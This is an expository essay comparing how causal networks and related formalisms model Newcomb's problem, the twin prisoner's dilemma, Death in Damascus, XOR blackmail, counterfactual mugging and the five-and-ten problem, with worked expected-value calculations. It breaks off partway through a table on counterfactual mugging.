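# Modelling self-referential decision problems: causal networks, reflexive graphs, factored sets, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesian models compared

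## Six decision problems and what a model of them must supply

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what the world is like. In its textbook form, the agent is separate from the world she is reasoning about. She has a list of acts, a list of possible states of the world, a probability for each state and a payoff for each pairing of act and state, and she picks the act with the highest average payoff. This works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect whether it rains. It works less well when the world contains someone who has predicted the agent's choice, a second copy of the agent, or a proof about what she will do. A model of such a world has to include the agent who is using the model. It is then no longer obvious which probabilities to assign to the states, or what it means to ask what would happen if she chose differently.

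Philosophers have argued over self-referential decision problems since 1969, mostly as tests of rival theories of rational choice. Researchers on artificial agents took them up later, because a program can have access to its own code and interact with copies of itself. Six of the problems differ enough that a formal model that handles one can fail on another.

### The six problems

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he predicted one-boxing, and he is right 99% of the time whichever she chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick's predictor is "almost certainly" right, while Yudkowsky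 and Soares (2017) use the 99% figure in *Functional Decision Theory*.

The twin prisoner's dilemma puts two copies of one program in separate rooms, where each cooperates or defects. Defecting raises a copy's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 10. If both cooperate, each gets 0, and if both defect, each gets −9. If only one defected, it would get 1 and the other would get −10. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. The other copy's cooperation corresponds to the million, and one's own defection to the extra thousand.

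Death in Damascus goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 work. Death tells the agent, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1. Death has already predicted which she will do and waits in that city, and surviving is worth $1,000 to her. The $1 cost and the perfect predictor come from the variant in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Once the agent is confident that she will choose one city, she has a reason to choose the other.

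In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that termites have infested the agent's house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether they are there. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and she would pay on receiving it, or if there are termites and she would not pay. Otherwise he sends nothing. XOR means "one or the other but not both". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version, in which a researcher writes to a stock-trading program about a possible scandal. Levinstein and Soares added the termites, and the 1% chance appears in the online article *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*.

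Counterfactual mugging begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000 if and only if she would have paid on heads. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem with heads and tails swapped. In both versions, the agent learns how the coin landed before she answers, so when she is asked to pay, she knows that paying will lose her $100 and cannot win her the $10,000.

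The five-and-ten problem involves no predictor. An agent that knows its own program and cares only about money chooses between $5 and $10. It can still conclude that taking the $10 would be worse. If it is going to take the $5, then "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including "I get nothing". Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the environment it reasons about, presents the problem and cites a 2013 note by Benya Fallenstein. Explaining why an agent would find such an argument and act on it requires a theorem of mathematical logic.

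In an ordinary decision, an act matters through its effects. In each of these problems, something in the world also depends on the agent's choice without being an effect of the act. Her act can't cause the contents of the box, the twin's choice or Death's destination, because the predictor filled the box before she reached for it, the twin is in another room, and Death set out yesterday. The letter and the $10,000 depend on what she would do if someone asked, and the $10,000 arrives only when nobody has asked. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's own reasoning about the choice depends on the choice. *Embedded Agency* describes the five-and-ten problem as one of cutting a single agent-shaped piece out of the world, and Newcomb's problem and its relatives as problems of what to do when the world contains several such pieces.

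### Acts, policies and three kinds of expected utility

An act is something the agent does on one occasion, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that specifies an act for every observation the agent might make, such as "pay if the letter comes, otherwise do nothing". The distinction makes no difference in Newcomb's problem or the twin problem, because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. It matters in the blackmail and mugging problems, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

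The payoff of act a in state s is u(a, s). The three main theories all recommend the act with the highest average payoff, but they use different probabilities to calculate that average.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. An agent who conditions on an act treats it as evidence. She drops the possibilities in which she doesn't perform it and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

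U_EDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Richard Jeffrey gave this account of preference in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In a later chapter, *Decision*, he returned to the account's difficulty with Newcomb's problem, where acts are only symptoms of conditions the agent would change if she could. If she has already observed something, such as a letter, she conditions on that as well.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the condition with an intervention, written "do" in Judea Pearl's notation. An intervention sets the act from outside, removing its dependence on its usual causes and leaving every other dependence unchanged, so only the effects of the act can change.

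U_CDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, moves the intervention further back, to the output F of the agent's decision function. This function is the mathematical rule that leads from her beliefs and goals to her choice. A brain or a program carries out the rule, and a twin or a predictor who works out what she will do may carry it out too.

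U_FDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(F = a)) · u(a, s)

This intervention changes every instance of the function together. The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* ranges over acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares add in a note that they would rather apply it to whole policies, replacing the act a with a policy π. The mugging requires the policy version because the outcome on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. On seeing heads, a follower of EDT or CDT revises her probabilities, whereas a follower of FDT uses the observation to identify which entry of her policy she is now carrying out.

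These differences are enough to make the theories disagree. EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing and cooperating with the twin, while CDT recommends two-boxing and defecting. Once the blackmail letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, and CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Only FDT, applied to policies, recommends paying the mugger. In Damascus, EDT and FDT recommend staying, but it is hard to get a recommendation from CDT that still holds once the agent learns it.

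### What each policy earns

A plainer calculation needs none of the three theories. Fix a policy in advance, early enough for any predictor to take it into account, and ask what an agent with that policy gets on average:

V(π) = Σₒ P_π(o) · u(o)

Here o ranges over the final outcomes, and P_π(o) is the probability of o when the agent follows policy π. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines the best policy the same way, but with losses instead of gains.

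In the blackmail problem, an agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time, and each letter costs her $1,000. When there are termites, no letter comes and she loses $1,000,000. Her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, so her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Termites are equally common in both cases, so being willing to pay only brings her more letters. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the scandal has a 0.4% chance and would cost $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. The same calculation gives an average loss of $100.2 million for payers and $0.6 million for refusers.

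In the mugging, by contrast, paying is better. Its expected value is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while refusing yields nothing however the coin lands.

| Problem | Better policy | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box: $990,000 | two-box: $11,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate: 0 | defect: −9 |
| Death in Damascus | stay: $0 | flee: −$1 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse: −$10,000 | pay: −$10,990 |
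| Counterfactual mugging | pay: $4,950 | refuse: $0 |
| Five-and-ten problem | take the $10: $10 | take the $5: $5 |

The table leaves out policies that randomise. For the twins it assumes that whoever fixes the policy fixes it in both copies, since they are one program. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for one-boxing. It is a slip, since 99% of a million is $990,000, the figure they give elsewhere.)

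### Why the benchmark is in dispute

FDT, applied to policies, agrees with the better column throughout, provided that the model correctly specifies what depends on the decision function. This agreement is weaker support for FDT than it appears, because the benchmark, like FDT, lets the predictor and the twin respond to the policy. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and still deny that the agent who ends up richer has chosen more rationally.

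She argues that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way two-boxing leaves the agent with $1,000 more than one-boxing would. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, states the principle behind this argument, which is never to choose an act that you know makes you worse off than some alternative you can identify. One-boxing violates this principle even when the agent gets $1 million. Ahmed replies that whatever supports the principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, where CDT itself appears to violate it.

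That leaves the causal theorist to explain why one-boxers end up richer. James Joyce answered in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this can happen. If a predictor gave money to everyone who picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, following that rule would be profitable but still silly. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which choice the agent makes, not to how she arrives at it, and that anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They add that a follower of CDT who heard about the problem before the prediction would bind herself to one-box, so CDT recommends its own replacement. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and see nothing irrational in it.

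The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, disputes its scoring. He argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agent does better depends on what one holds fixed. If two agents both already face an ordinary blackmailer with a damaging secret and a small demand, the one who pays does better than the one who refuses and is ruined. The refuser does better only if one also counts the blackmailers who never approached her. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them. But the best design still depends on the agent's environment, since someone might make a habit of punishing followers of FDT, and there are other ways to get the same behaviour. For example, a causal decision theorist who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate without any new theory.

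In XOR blackmail, both ways of scoring favour refusing, which saves $1,000 once the letter has arrived and $990 on average beforehand. The two differ most in the mugging. The calculation that favours paying assigns a probability of one half to each side of the coin without justifying it, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where that half comes from once the agent knows how the coin landed. Professional philosophers also disagree about the older Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

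The benchmark is still useful as a fixed standard for comparing models. If a model's recommendation differs from the benchmark, the model is not necessarily wrong, but it should be possible to find the assumption that causes the difference.

### What a representation has to supply

Such assumptions enter before any theory is applied, starting with which worlds are possible. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, a model must specify whether there is a world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million. The argument for taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed requires such a world, at least as something to reason about. The benchmark gives it probability zero. The choice of possible worlds can also affect simple calculations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* computes the value of paying the blackmailer by subtracting the $1,000 in every state, which gives a loss of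 $11,000 when the chance of termites is 1%. But an agent who would pay and has termites never gets a letter, so it pays nothing in that state and the loss should be $10,990. Such impossible combinations are easy to include by mistake, though here the error does not change the recommendation.

A model must also specify what depends on what, which correlations alone do not determine. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction may be as reliable as before, but it no longer depends on how this agent decides, so FDT recommends two-boxing. A model of XOR blackmail must include both dependence and mere correlation, because the letter depends on the agent's policy and the termites do not. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky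 and Soares have no comparable method for the wider dependence that FDT needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

A model must also define "if I did otherwise". Conditioning gives no answer for an act with probability zero, and an agent that knows its own program may know which act it will not perform. Adding a little randomness makes the conditional probability defined but does not make it sensible. Suppose an agent will turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it is broken, so it always turns left, whatever lies to the right. Intervention avoids this problem, but it needs the act to appear as a single variable that one can set, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that an accurate description of a machine made of transistors contains one. Under FDT, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output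 other than its actual one. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function in fact outputs "one-box", supposing otherwise would prove the opaque box both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly every day about conjectures that may turn out false. They regard the lack of a formal account of such reasoning as a technical gap, but any formal version of FDT has to supply one.

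Finally, a model must settle what happens when the agent predicts its own act. In Death in Damascus, the more confident the agent is that it will go to one city, the better the other looks. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 because it believes that taking the $10 would be worse, and since it never takes the $10, it never observes anything that could show the belief to be wrong. The model needs a fixed point, which is an assignment of probabilities to the agent's acts that remains correct once the agent has responded to it. Death in Damascus has no fixed point in which the agent is certain of its act and does what CDT recommends. The five-and-ten problem can have one at $10 and another at $5, and a model that admits both must specify which one the agent ends up in.

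## Newcomb's problem, the twins and the blackmail letter as causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect and the arrows never form a cycle. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents. Judea Pearl developed the theory of these networks for reasoning about causes in general, and decision theorists use them to make CDT precise.

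Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains them with a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, both of these affect how wet the sidewalk is, and the wetness affects how slippery it is. The probability of a summer day with no rain, the sprinkler on, and a damp and treacherous sidewalk is the product of one entry from each table: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%. In general,

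P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of xᵢ. This is the factorisation of the network, and it can be false. The slipperiness table has no column for the season, so the network is wrong if the season affects slipperiness in some way other than through wetness.

Now suppose that someone pours water on the sidewalk. Seeing a wet sidewalk is a reason to think that it has rained, but making it wet isn't. To represent the second case, one deletes the table for wetness and keeps the others:

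P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xⱼ = b)) = Πᵢ≠ⱼ P(xᵢ | paᵢ) if xⱼ = b, and 0 otherwise

This is the truncated factorisation. Rain keeps its old probability, and only slipperiness, which lies downstream of the water, can change.

For a decision problem, the procedure has four steps.

1. List the variables: the act, the payoff, and whatever else the payoff depends on.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y only if changing X from outside would change Y. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, add a common cause.
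3. Fill in the tables, including one for the act. The agent therefore has probabilities for her own choice, and an act needs a probability above zero if she is going to condition on it.
4. Condition on what the agent has observed, intervene on each act in turn, and compare the average payoffs. For EDT, condition on the act instead of intervening.

### Newcomb's problem with a predisposition

The act and the prediction both affect the payoff, so each has an arrow to it. The 99% correlation between the act and the prediction is harder to represent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, first draw an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow represents the correlation correctly but isn't causal, because the predictor has finished before the agent acts. An arrow from the prediction to the act wouldn't be causal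 either, because changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. They therefore add a node for the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, with arrows to both the act and the prediction.

The choice between these graphs affects what CDT recommends, even though they can assign the same probabilities to everything the agent might observe. If the arrow from act to prediction stayed in, intervening on the act would also change the prediction, and CDT would recommend one-boxing. It recommends two-boxing only in the graph with the predisposition.

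The modeller also has to decide where the predictor's 1% error goes. Suppose that each predisposition has a probability of one half, that the agent always acts on it, and that the predictor misreads it 1% of the time. He is then right 99% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers, and this would hold for any other mix of predispositions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the error in the act instead. Their hidden state is the content of the box, which is full half the time, and the agent one-boxes with probability 99% if it is full and 1% if it is empty. This gives the right accuracy only because full and empty boxes are equally common. If 90% of the boxes were full, about 8% of two-boxers would find the million. (An arrow from the box to the act isn't causal either, but an intervention on the act removes it.)

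With either set of tables, conditioning on the act gives

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An intervention leaves the prediction alone. If q is the probability that the box is full, then

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With q at one half, these come to $500,000 and $501,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for any q. (One worked example by Everitt and colleagues gives $500,500 for two-boxing, a slip they correct in later tables.)

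A predictor with more than 50.05% accuracy is enough for conditioning to favour one-boxing, but this depends on how well the agent knows herself. Suppose she can observe her predisposition and has a small chance of acting against it. Her act then gives her no further information about the prediction, so conditioning agrees with intervening. In 1984 Ellery Eells defended EDT using this kind of self-knowledge and, as Yudkowsky recounts, concluded that an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, finds something similar for a predictor who estimates the probability that the agent will one-box and fills the box with that probability. Conditioning then favours two-boxing if she thinks he knows no more about her than she does, and one-boxing if she thinks he knows nearly everything. The figure of $990,000 therefore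 applies only to an agent who can't read her own predisposition as well as the predictor can.

Intervening on the act also assumes that the predictor does not foresee the intervention. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could estimate the probabilities CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignment. With q at one half, the predictor in such an experiment would be right only half the time. A causal decision theorist can reply that this is what it means to ask about the effects of the act alone. But her calculation still gives substantial weight to combinations of act and prediction that are rare in the problem as stated.

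### The twins with a shared program

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. The common cause is now the program, with an arrow to each copy's act, and both acts affect the payoff. Suppose the agent believes that each copy does whatever the program does, and that the program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Her payoff is 0 conditional on her cooperating, since her twin cooperates too, and −9 conditional on her defecting.

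Intervening on her act removes the arrow from the program to her act but leaves the arrow to her twin's act in place. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth −10(1 − p) and defecting is worth 1 more. When p is one half, cooperating is worth −5 and defecting is worth −4. Half the probability in each calculation goes to outcomes in which the copies act differently, which two copies of one deterministic program cannot do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their formalism. Their graphs leave out the link between the copies because it is logical rather than causal.

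Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a programmer could alter one copy after the copying and before the game, she should make it defect, which is the answer the intervention gives. The network describes her position exactly, since she can change one act without changing the other. It is a much less accurate description of the position of someone writing the program for both copies.

Conditioning and intervening can disagree even when the twins aren't perfect copies. If the twin matches the agent's act with probability r whatever she does, conditioning gives expected values of −10(1 − r) for cooperating and 1 − 10r for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever r is above 55%. Intervening still favours defecting by 1.

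### The blackmail letter as a common effect

XOR blackmail needs more variables. Soares and Fallenstein draw their earlier version, with a scandal in place of termites, using four nodes: the scandal, the researcher's choice whether to write, the agent's choice whether to pay, and the payoff. The network here, constructed from the same definitions, has separate nodes for the prediction and the letter. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition (what she would do if a letter came) to the prediction and to her act, and from the prediction and the termites to the letter. Another arrow runs from the letter to the act, because she can pay only if someone asks. The termites and the act affect the payoff.

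If she is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, there are four possible cases:

| Termites | Predisposition | Letter | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | pay | yes | −$1,000 | 49.5% |
| no | refuse | no | $0 | 49.5% |
| yes | pay | no | −$1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| yes | refuse | yes | −$1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Before any letter arrives, her predisposition is independent of the termites. But the letter is an effect of both, and learning about a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. Sprinklers and summer rain may be unrelated, but someone who finds the sidewalk wet and sees no rain will suspect the sprinkler. Likewise, once the letter arrives, knowing either her predisposition or whether there are termites reveals the other, because the predictor is perfect. In the only two cases in the table that include a letter, she either pays and there are no termites,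 or refuses and there are.

Once she has the letter, her loss is therefore $1,000 conditional on paying and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing, so EDT recommends paying. Paying seems to rule out termites, although it has no effect on whether she has them.

An intervention removes this illusion by cutting the arrows from the predisposition and the letter into the act. The probability of termites given the letter stays at 1% (0.5% out of 50%) whichever act she considers, so the expected loss is $11,000 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses. The 1% depends on the even split between payers and refusers, but refusing saves $1,000 whatever the split. An agent who was sure that she would refuse would take the letter as proof of termites, and her expected losses would be $1,001,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing.

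The $11,000 figure again comes from Levinstein and Soares, and it still includes the impossible case in which someone who pays has termites and gets a letter.

Soares and Fallenstein offer their version as a case that Eells's defence can't handle. Judging by the termite network, the defence seems to fail because the predictor is perfect, so an agent who knows her predisposition also knows her act. The other act then has probability zero, and EDT can't compare the two.

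### Two queries and three problems

| Problem | Better policy | Conditioning on the act | Intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |

Neither conditioning on the act nor intervening on it matches the policy benchmark in all three problems. The network correctly shows that the act doesn't change the box, the twin or the termites, and how it can still be evidence about each of them. Conditioning keeps all of these correlations and intervening removes them all, but the benchmark treats the cases differently because the prediction and the twin's choice vary with the agent's policy and the termites don't.

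Intervening on the predisposition, or on the shared program, would reproduce the benchmark in each case. The question then becomes which policy to have rather than which act to perform, and mechanised causal graphs include a policy node for this purpose. A causal decision theorist will object that her predisposition is already in place when she chooses, so she cannot set it any more than she can set the contents of the box.

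### Conditioning on a sequence of acts

It might seem that EDT could reach the benchmark without any intervention, by conditioning on more than one act. Everitt and colleagues work out what EDT and CDT become when an agent alternates between acting and observing. Their network has a hidden state s that can influence every act and every observation, and earlier acts and observations influence later ones. The value of an act a after a history h is

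V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | …) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where e is the next observation, which also carries the payoff u(e), and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy. The theories differ in what replaces the dots. Action-evidential decision theory conditions on the history and the next act. Policy-evidential decision theory conditions on the history and the whole remaining policy. Sequential CDT conditions on the history and intervenes on the next act. It has no separate policy version, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later acts as well leaves the next observation's probability unchanged. Later interventions carry no evidence about anything earlier. All three theories also require time consistency, so a plan counts only if the agent would still follow it at every later step.

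One of their examples shows how the evidential versions can differ. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, counts this plan as evidence that she is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count her plan as evidence, so she sees the doctor. Under sequential CDT, she sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

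In another example, the agent in Newcomb's problem can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she two-boxes. If she signs before the prediction, then under sequential CDT signing and one-boxing is worth $700,000, while two-boxing without a contract is worth $501,000, so the theory recommends buying the contract. Both evidential theories recommend one-boxing without it, for $990,000.

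The two evidential theories do less well if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once she has seen the contents, one-boxing is no longer evidence about them, so either theory recommends taking both boxes. Knowing this, she avoids looking. At the outset, the policy of looking and then one-boxing whatever the box contains also has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, but she would abandon it after looking.

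Conditioning on the policy also fails in XOR blackmail, and time consistency is not the only reason. Everitt and colleagues condition on the set of histories consistent with a policy, and the following calculation applies their definition to the four cases above. (They require every act to have some chance in every hidden state, so strictly the predictor needs a tiny error rate, which hardly changes the figures.) If no letter comes, the history is consistent with "pay if a letter comes" even when the agent would have refused. Conditioning on that policy therefore removes only the case in which she has termites, gets a letter and refuses. The expected loss is then (0.495 × $1,000 + 0.005 × $1,000,000) / 0.995, or about $5,523. Conditioning on "refuse if a letter comes" removes only the case in which she pays, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 / 0.505, or about $19,802. Paying therefore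 looks better even before the letter arrives, although the benchmark favours refusing. The recommendation is reversed because behaving consistently with a policy is weaker evidence than having it.

### Identical computations and the Markov condition

All these calculations rely on the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not affect. When the condition fails, the network is usually missing a common cause. Yudkowsky imagines rolling a die, writing the result on two slips of paper, and sending them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place someone rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. A network without a node for the original roll would treat the two sums as independent, and adding the node corrects this.

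He then replaces the dice with two calculators, each set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer inspects both transistor by transistor but doesn't work out the product. Someone tells her the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each answer a probability of one half. She now knows every physical cause of what each screen will show. By the Markov condition, the screens should be independent for her, with a 50% chance they disagree. But she is sure they will agree. She might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, and the same for a bet that the Neptunian screen shows 669,168. She would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both happen.

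The twins face this problem when they can read their own code. Suppose the agent has read the whole program but can find out what it does only by deciding. She now knows the common cause in her network, but the table for each act still gives cooperating a probability of one half, so her act is no longer evidence about her twin's. Conditioning gives −5 for cooperating and −4 for defecting, so even EDT recommends defecting against an exact copy. Reading the code has made the network's answer worse, although the agent has learned nothing that would let the copies act differently.

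Yudkowsky adds the missing variable, the output of the computation, with an arrow to every device that carries it out. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows, so someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need it. He doesn't claim that a mathematical result physically acts on objects. With this node, the screens agree again, and conditioning gives the twins 0 for cooperating and −9 for defecting.

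The Markov argument is therefore an objection to networks that contain only physical causes, and one can answer it without giving up causal networks. But the extra node does not change what CDT recommends. An intervention on one twin's act cuts every arrow into that act, including the one from the output node, so defecting is again better by 1. To favour cooperation, the intervention has to be on the output node, which changes all the copies together. The agent also has to know which physical processes share that node. This is easy to tell for two calculators with the same keys pressed, but much harder for a predictor who knows the agent well but has never run her program.

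## Death in Damascus, counterfactual mugging and five-and-ten as causal Bayesian networks

Conditioning on the act and intervening on it each gave a definite recommendation for Newcomb's problem, the twins and the blackmail letter, even where it differed from the benchmark. The other three problems cause different kinds of trouble, which a modeller can spot in the network's tables before applying any decision theory.

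### Death in Damascus and the agent's forecast of herself

*Cheating Death in Damascus* draws the same network as for Newcomb's problem. The agent's predisposition affects both her act and where Death goes, and these two settle the outcome. Let p be her probability that she will stay. Death never errs, so p is also her probability that he is waiting in Damascus. An intervention on her act leaves his location alone, which gives

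- staying: $1,000 × (1 − p)
- fleeing: $1,000 × p − $1

The more confident she is that she will choose an act, the worse that act looks. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, which gives her a reason to flee. But if she becomes sure that she will flee, staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing loses $1. If she then becomes sure that she will stay, staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999.

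In Newcomb's problem, the unknown probability q that the opaque box was full dropped out of the comparison. Here fleeing is better than staying by 2,000p − 1,001 dollars, which is negative when p is below 0.5005 and positive when it is above. The feature to look for is therefore a difference between two acts' values that depends on the agent's probability for her own act and can change sign with it. The predictor need not be perfect, since the reversal occurs whenever Death's probability of being right, assumed the same for either choice, is above 50.05%.

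EDT avoids the reversal by conditioning on the act. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so EDT recommends staying. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a CDT agent reasons as though Death could foresee everything it does except its final decision.

### Ratifiability and step-by-step deliberation

Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should evaluate her options as she expects to see them once she has decided. A decision is ratifiable if, given that she has made it, no other act looks better. One can test this in the network by conditioning on the predisposition that goes with the decision and then intervening on the act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has decided to two-box expects $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from switching, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who has decided to one-box expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from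 switching, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable.

Neither act passes the ratifiability test in Death in Damascus. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023), Gibbard and Harper therefore thought indecision was the correct result. The test reveals the instability but doesn't determine where the agent should go.

In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent raises her probability for an act while that act looks better than the alternative, and she recalculates as the probability changes. James Joyce used this model to argue that CDT does not recommend fleeing to an agent who is 90% sure she will stay. Her first calculation is evidence about what she will do, and therefore about where Death is, so she shouldn't act until she has taken it into account.

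Suppose that at each step she changes p by 1/4,000 of the dollar difference between the two acts' values. Starting from 0.9, p falls to about 0.70, then 0.60, then 0.55, and it approaches 0.5005. At that point both acts are worth $499.50 and deliberation stops. The steps have to be small because if she became certain of whichever act looked better, she would switch between the two cities forever.

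Causal theorists disagree about what she should do at the end. Joyce allows her to go to either city. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT then determines what she should believe but not what she should do. If she can use a random device, staying with probability 0.5005 and fleeing otherwise is a ratifiable mixed act. For a version in which survival is worth 10, fleeing reduces the payoff by 1 and Death is 99% accurate, Khan gives the probability of fleeing as 0.474, but the two values in Khan's payoff table are equal when that probability is about 0.449. A reflective oracle builds this kind of randomisation into the model.

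None of this helps her survive if Death can also predict the random device, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes. She dies in either city and sometimes pays $1 for the journey, so she loses about 50 cents on average compared with staying. The $499.50 she calculated for each act includes a large chance of escaping, although she knows she won't escape.

Arif Ahmed devised a variant in which this mistake costs more. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict. Buying it is worth $499, because she then survives half the time instead of certainly dying. But CDT treats each choice as an intervention that leaves the probability of Death's location fixed. Whatever that probability is, going to at least one of the cities gives her a survival chance of 50% or more at no charge. CDT therefore values staying or fleeing at $500 or more and recommends against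 the coin.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* offers another variant, meant to show that a better account of deliberation would not fix CDT. The agent can stay, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. If Death's location is held fixed, both cities are better than Olympus wherever he is, so no standard version of CDT permits the climb. Yet a climber ends up with $500, and everyone else dies with nothing. A causal theorist can answer that the climber would have done better in either city, since Death was waiting on the mountain. That is true under an intervention, but an agent who had chosen a city would have met Death there.

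Deliberation can also change what EDT recommends. Khan examines a model by Huttegger, which develops Ellery Eells's defence of EDT. In this model, the agent's act gradually stops being evidence about the world as she learns her own beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up two-boxing however this process unfolds. In Death in Damascus, her choice depends on how it unfolds. In the version Khan finds most plausible, her two conditional probabilities for Death's location move towards their average, which is one half if Death is equally reliable about both cities. With the payoffs used here, staying is then worth $500 and fleeing $499, so she stays. She ends up certain that she will stay in Damascus but gives Death only an even chance of being there, which is hard to reconcile with his record.

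Instability also arises outside CDT. Hoang imagines n closed boxes and a predictor who knows exactly what probability the agent gives to choosing each. The predictor puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of at most 1/n. She can work out which box that is, yet with ten boxes she thinks she is at least 90% likely to miss the prize. Conditioning on the act does not help, because the prize's location depends on her forecast of her choice and not only on the choice itself.

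### Counterfactual mugging and the missing branch

The following network for counterfactual mugging uses the definitions from the previous section. The agent's predisposition (whether she would pay if asked) affects the prediction and her act. The coin affects the act, because the predictor asks for money only on heads. The coin, the prediction and the act all affect the payoff. If she is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, there are four equally likely cases:

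| Coin | Predisposition | Payoff | Probability before the toss | Probability after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | pay | −$100 | 25% | 50% |
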